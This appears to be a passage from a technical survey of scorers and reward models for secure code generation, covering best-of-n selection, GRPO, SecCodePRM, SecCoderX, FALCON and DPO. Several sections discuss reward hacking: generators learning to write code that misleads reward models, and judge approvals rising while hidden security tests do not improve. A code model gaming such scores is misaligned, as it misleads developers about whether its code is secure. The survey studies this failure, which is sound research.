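Developers can use a scorer to choose among the programs that a code generator writes, or to train the generator. Both uses favour the program with the highest score, so they expose the scorer's mistakes more often than a test on random pairs does. Scorers built specifically for security have produced modest gains in code that both works and is secure. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Paul and colleagues report training a generator against their own models, and no other study discussed here trained one against a CodeFavor or Themis model. How such training would affect security remains an open question.

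### Choosing the best of several programs

In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n programs for one instruction, the scorer rates each, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the generator, so it must write n programs for every request.

Suppose a scorer ranks programs perfectly, except that it gives its highest score to any program with an unsafe call to `os.popen`, and 1% of the generator's programs contain one. Only about 2% of random pairs include exactly one such program, so the scorer ranks 98% of pairs correctly. But best-of-n selection picks an unsafe program whenever the candidates include at least one. The chance of that is 10% with 10 candidates, 18% with 20 and 63% with 100. Sampling more candidates usually improves the best program available, but it also makes the scorer more likely to select an unsafe one.

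### Rewarding a generator during training

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the generator's weights. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The generator writes a group of programs for one instruction.
2. The scorer gives each program a reward.
3. Training compares each reward with the group's average and makes the above-average programs more likely.
4. The updated generator writes new programs, and the cycle repeats.

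If every program in a group gets the same security score, as happened with the analyser in *SecureCodeRL*, that score has no effect on the update.

Best-of-n selection can only pick from what the generator already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare mistake common. If each round of training doubled the odds of an unsafe `os.popen` call, the share of programs containing one would rise from 1% to 56% in seven rounds. Much rarer mistakes also appear during training. Ten programs for each of 24,000 instructions make 240,000 programs, so a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 programs would appear about 24 times.

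### How well Themis ranks 40 programs

Paul and colleagues tested ranking on competition problems, with 40 solutions per problem in each of C++, Java and Python. Several open LLMs wrote the solutions, and test runs showed which were correct. Hits@10 measures how well a reward model places fully correct solutions in its top ten. The rank correlation compares the model's whole ranking with the test results; 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

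They also measured accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect programs deliberately altered to mislead automated judges. The table gives the range across the three languages for these tests, next to each model's accuracy on the ordinary correctness pairs in the Themis benchmark. All figures except the correlations are percentages.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Hits@10 | Rank correlation | Altered pairs |
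|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 97.4–98.6 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 81.4–83.0 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 94.8–96.3 | 0.44 | 72.0–74.5 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 94.7–96.4 | 0.44 to 0.45 | 71.7–75.4 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 84.0–86.8 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 50.2–53.1 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 71.9–78.6 | 0.26 to 0.30 | 55.9–63.5 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 24.9–29.3 | −0.06 to 0.13 | 52.4–54.5 |

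Accuracy on pairs did not reliably predict how well a model ranked a larger set of solutions. Athene-RM-70B and CodeScaler-8B, a reward model specialised in correctness, were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but CodeScaler was far better at finding correct solutions among 40. Athene seems to have done little better than a random ranking, which would put any given solution in the top ten 25% of the time.

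Themis-RM-32B did best on both tests, though Hits@10 is a lenient measure for best-of-n selection, which uses only the top-ranked program. It was wrong on about one altered pair in six, compared with one ordinary pair in 17. The two sets contain different programs, so the alterations may not explain the whole difference. Size mattered more on the altered pairs, where the smallest Themis model scored close to chance. A small model may therefore be adequate for labelling a fixed dataset but risky as a training reward, because the generator can learn to write code that misleads the reward model.

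Both tests measure correctness. A similar test for security could have Themis rank 40 solutions to each CWEval task.

### Scoring code step by step

The scorer in *SecCodePRM* learns from labels on parts of a program instead of preferences between programs. It divides code into steps, roughly the blocks between blank lines, and estimates whether each step is safe given the code before it. This makes it a process reward model, which can judge a program while the generator is still writing it.

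Most of the labels come from comparing a vulnerable function with its patched version. Steps that the patch changed in the vulnerable function count as vulnerable, and all other steps in both versions count as safe. Analysers and human experts supplied some of the underlying security labels. The method assumes that every change in the patch concerns the flaw, so an unrelated edit would produce a wrong label.

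In two of the available datasets, vulnerable programs were on average about three to four times as long as safe ones. The researchers excluded this data because the scorer could have learned to flag code for being long.

Each step's score is the probability that it is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable. To judge a whole program, the method averages the scores r with weights proportional to

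exp(−r / τ)

where τ controls how strongly low scores dominate. For example, suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6. Their plain average is 0.37, which suggests safe code. With τ = 0.5, the weighted average is −0.46, because one dangerous step can make a program insecure however safe the rest is.

In the CWEval experiment, the scorer chose one of 20 programs for each task. The table compares its choices with those based on the generator's own probabilities and those of QwenPRM, a general process reward model with no security training. For each method, the table shows the percentage of tasks on which the chosen program worked and the percentage on which it was also secure.

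| Generator | Chosen by | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30B | Generator's probability | 67.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen, 30B | QwenPRM | 73.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, 30B | SecCodePRM | 78.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen, 7B | Generator's probability | 56.8 | 32.7 |
| Qwen, 7B | QwenPRM | 57.1 | 38.7 |
| Qwen, 7B | SecCodePRM | 59.7 | 42.9 |

On CWEval, whose tests are independent of the patches and analysers used to produce SecCodePRM's labels, SecCodePRM increased security without reducing the number of working programs. About half of the 13-point gain with the larger generator came from choosing more programs that worked. Among the working programs, the secure share rose from 62% to 70%. QwenPRM achieved roughly half of the gain with each generator, so much of the benefit doesn't require security training.

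With the 7B generator, QwenPRM scored slightly higher than SecCodePRM when only one of five chosen programs had to succeed, at 51.3% against 49.6%, a difference of two tasks out of 119. SecCodePRM's advantage is clearest when the user wants a single program.

### Using a vulnerability detector as the reward

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes SecCoderX, which trains a code generator with GRPO. Its reward model takes a program and the name of a weakness, then generates reasoning and a verdict on whether the program has that weakness. The labels come from existing vulnerability detection datasets, built mostly from real security fixes. GPT-4.1 generated reasoning for about 37,000 examples, and the reward model was then trained further with a reward for each correct answer.

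Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the instructions for training the generator. Given vulnerable code, it described hypothetical projects in which such code might occur and wrote tasks likely to produce the same weakness. The resulting 24,000 tasks cover 24 weakness types and five languages. Each task targets a known weakness, so the reward model only has to check for that one.

The reward model is unreliable. Across four detection benchmarks, its average precision was 59% and its recall 81%. If half the test programs were vulnerable, as the results suggest, it must also have flagged more than half of the secure ones. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67.9%, slightly above the 66.7% it would get by flagging every program in a balanced test. It can still help in training if it flags vulnerable programs more often than secure ones, because each update depends on comparisons across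 many programs.

Writing tests for 24,000 tasks would be expensive, so SecCoderX instead rewards programs that resemble what the generator wrote for the same task before training. The full reward is

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is 1 if the code has the required markers around it. Security is 2 if the reward model finds no weakness and 0 if it finds one. Length is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. Similarity measures how alike the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

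A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6, and an insecure one of normal length earns 2. An empty program with no similarity earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the formula no longer rewards deleting all the code. As an odd side effect, a program whose length is outside the limits earns −1 if the reward model classifies it as insecure, but −3 or less if the model classifies it as secure.

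The researchers measured the result with the Effective Safety Rate, which multiplies each program's functionality score by 1 if the program is secure and 0 if it isn't. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.5, while an insecure program scores 0 even if it passes every test. The table gives the rate as a percentage before and after training.

| Generator | CWEval | CyberSecEval | Average |
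|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 19.0 → 18.1 | 21.0 → 25.8 | 20.0 → 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 30.4 → 34.3 | 26.5 → 29.5 | 28.4 → 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.9 → 34.3 | 32.0 → 37.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 |

The paper reports a relative gain of about 10%, which is an average absolute gain of 2.0 to 3.5 points. The average functionality score rose by 2.4 points for CodeLlama and fell by about one point for each Qwen model, so little working code was lost.

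CyberSecEval and CWEval both measure security without using the reward model. On CyberSecEval, an analyser checked the code's security and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code worked. The results are less convincing on CWEval's tests, where one generator got slightly worse.

The reward model seems to contribute. When the researchers removed the security reward for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the average rate fell from 35.8% to 33.2%, not far above the 32.5% before training.

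### When the score improves but the code doesn't

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether optimising a security signal makes code more secure. GPT-5.4-mini wrote solutions to the CWEval tasks and revised them over five rounds using one of four kinds of feedback, without seeing the benchmark's own tests. The table shows, for each source of feedback, the change in the share of programs it rated secure and the change in the share that passed the hidden tests for both function and security.

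| Source of feedback | Rated secure | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON, which attacks the running program | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| LLM judge reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| LLM-written attacks with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The LLM judge approved many more programs by the end, but the number that passed the hidden tests did not increase. A developer who relied on the judge would have mistaken the rising approvals for steady progress.

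Le and colleagues' system, FALCON, has an LLM write attacks without stating the expected results, then runs them and checks the record of what the program did. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 judged such records correctly 88% of the time, but source code only 61% of the time. CWEval also runs attacks, so FALCON's feedback is closer to its tests than feedback from tools that analyze code without running it. This similarity probably helped FALCON, although it had no access to the tests.

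Le and colleagues then used several signals, including SecCodePRM, as rewards in reinforcement learning. Every generator learned to increase its own reward, but at both generator sizes, the one trained with FALCON did better on held-out tests than the one trained with SecCodePRM. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. SecCodePRM's scores therefore contain useful information, but it is safer to use them alongside evidence from running the code.

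### Training directly on secure and insecure pairs

A developer who already has preference pairs can train the generator on them without a separate reward model. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the generator to reproduce the chosen programs and ignores the rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

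Here π is the probability the generator assigns to a program, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with β log(π/π₀) as the score, so the generator acts as its own reward model.

Because only the difference between the scores matters, DPO can make the secure program less likely along with the insecure one. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible programs, whose starting probabilities are 0.3 for the chosen one, 0.2 for the rejected one and 0.5 for a third outside the pair. Training could change these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The loss would be zero, but the generator would write the third program most of the time, and the data contain no information about whether that program is secure.

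Yin and colleagues made their security pairs by inserting vulnerabilities into working solutions to competition problems, using a method from *ProSec*. The pairs don't come from human votes, despite the paper's title. Across six generators, the share of secure code was 70% to 77% before training, 72% to 81% after DPO and 84% to 90% after fine-tuning. Adding DPO after fine-tuning made little difference.

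*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) got much better results from preference training, using a related loss called SimPO. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote instructions likely to lead to code with a weakness, and the generator being trained wrote a program for each. If an analyser flagged the program, the generator wrote a fix. The analyser then confirmed the fix, so its verdicts served as the preference labels. Training on the generator's own code may have helped, because the pairs contain mistakes that it makes.

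A secure program and its insecure counterpart are often nearly identical, so Saqib and colleagues adapted SimPO to apply the preference loss only to the tokens that differ. Their method, localized preference optimization, uses ordinary fine-tuning on the rest. After this training, 11.4% of the programs StarCoder2 generated had a security warning, compared with 32.0% when the preference loss covered every token.

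The table compares one generator from each study. Figures are percentages before and after training.

| | Source of the labels | Insecure code | Solved ordinary problems | Judge of security in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, CodeLlama 7B | Analyser | 52.0 → 26.0 | 34.5 → 39.9 | The same analyser |
| Saqib and colleagues, CodeLlama 7B | GPT-4o, with fixes guided by CodeQL and Bandit | 55.6 → 15.6 | 30.4 → 37.2 | CodeQL and Bandit |
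| Yin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, fine-tuning only | Deliberately inserted flaws | 29.8 → 13.2 | Not part of the security test | CyberSecEval's analyser |

These reductions are much larger than SecCoderX's gains, but they are less reliable measures of security. Xu et al. and Saqib et al. each used the same analysers to prepare the training data and to test the result, so their tests can't show whether the generators also write fewer of the flaws that those analysers miss.

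Saqib and colleagues also found that without the fine-tuning term, StarCoder2's rate of insecure code fell further, from 11.4% to 8.0%, but the share of ordinary problems it solved dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%. They note that analysers can count code as secure when it doesn't parse.

Xu and colleagues guard against this with a second set of pairs in which ordinary code is preferred to security-hardened code for ordinary instructions. Keeping only 10% of those pairs gave the lowest rate of vulnerable code, about 6%, but the generator then solved only 15% of ordinary problems. With 70% of the pairs, 26% of the code was vulnerable and the generator solved 45% of ordinary problems.

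Even with the extra pairs, ProSec may make models write less working code on security tasks. When SecCoderX's developers retested the ProSec version of CodeLlama, it still solved 26% of ordinary problems on the first attempt, but its average functionality score on security tasks fell from 39% to 21%, and its Effective Safety Rate fell from 20% to 12%. Xu and colleagues tested function only on ordinary problems, so they could have missed this loss. The retest comes from a competing project, but CWEval's own tests also showed a drop in function, from 42% to 27%.

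For efficiency, DPO after fine-tuning was more useful. Yin and colleagues labelled 3,358 pairs by counting processor instructions. For five of the six generators, adding DPO after fine-tuning raised the share of programs that were more efficient than a reference solution, among those that passed their tests. They suggest this is because a faster solution than the chosen one often exists, so moving away from the training example can be an improvement. But DPO sometimes reduced the number of working programs. It improved the chance that at least one of five attempts was both correct and more efficient than the reference for only four of the six generators, and by less than half a point each time.
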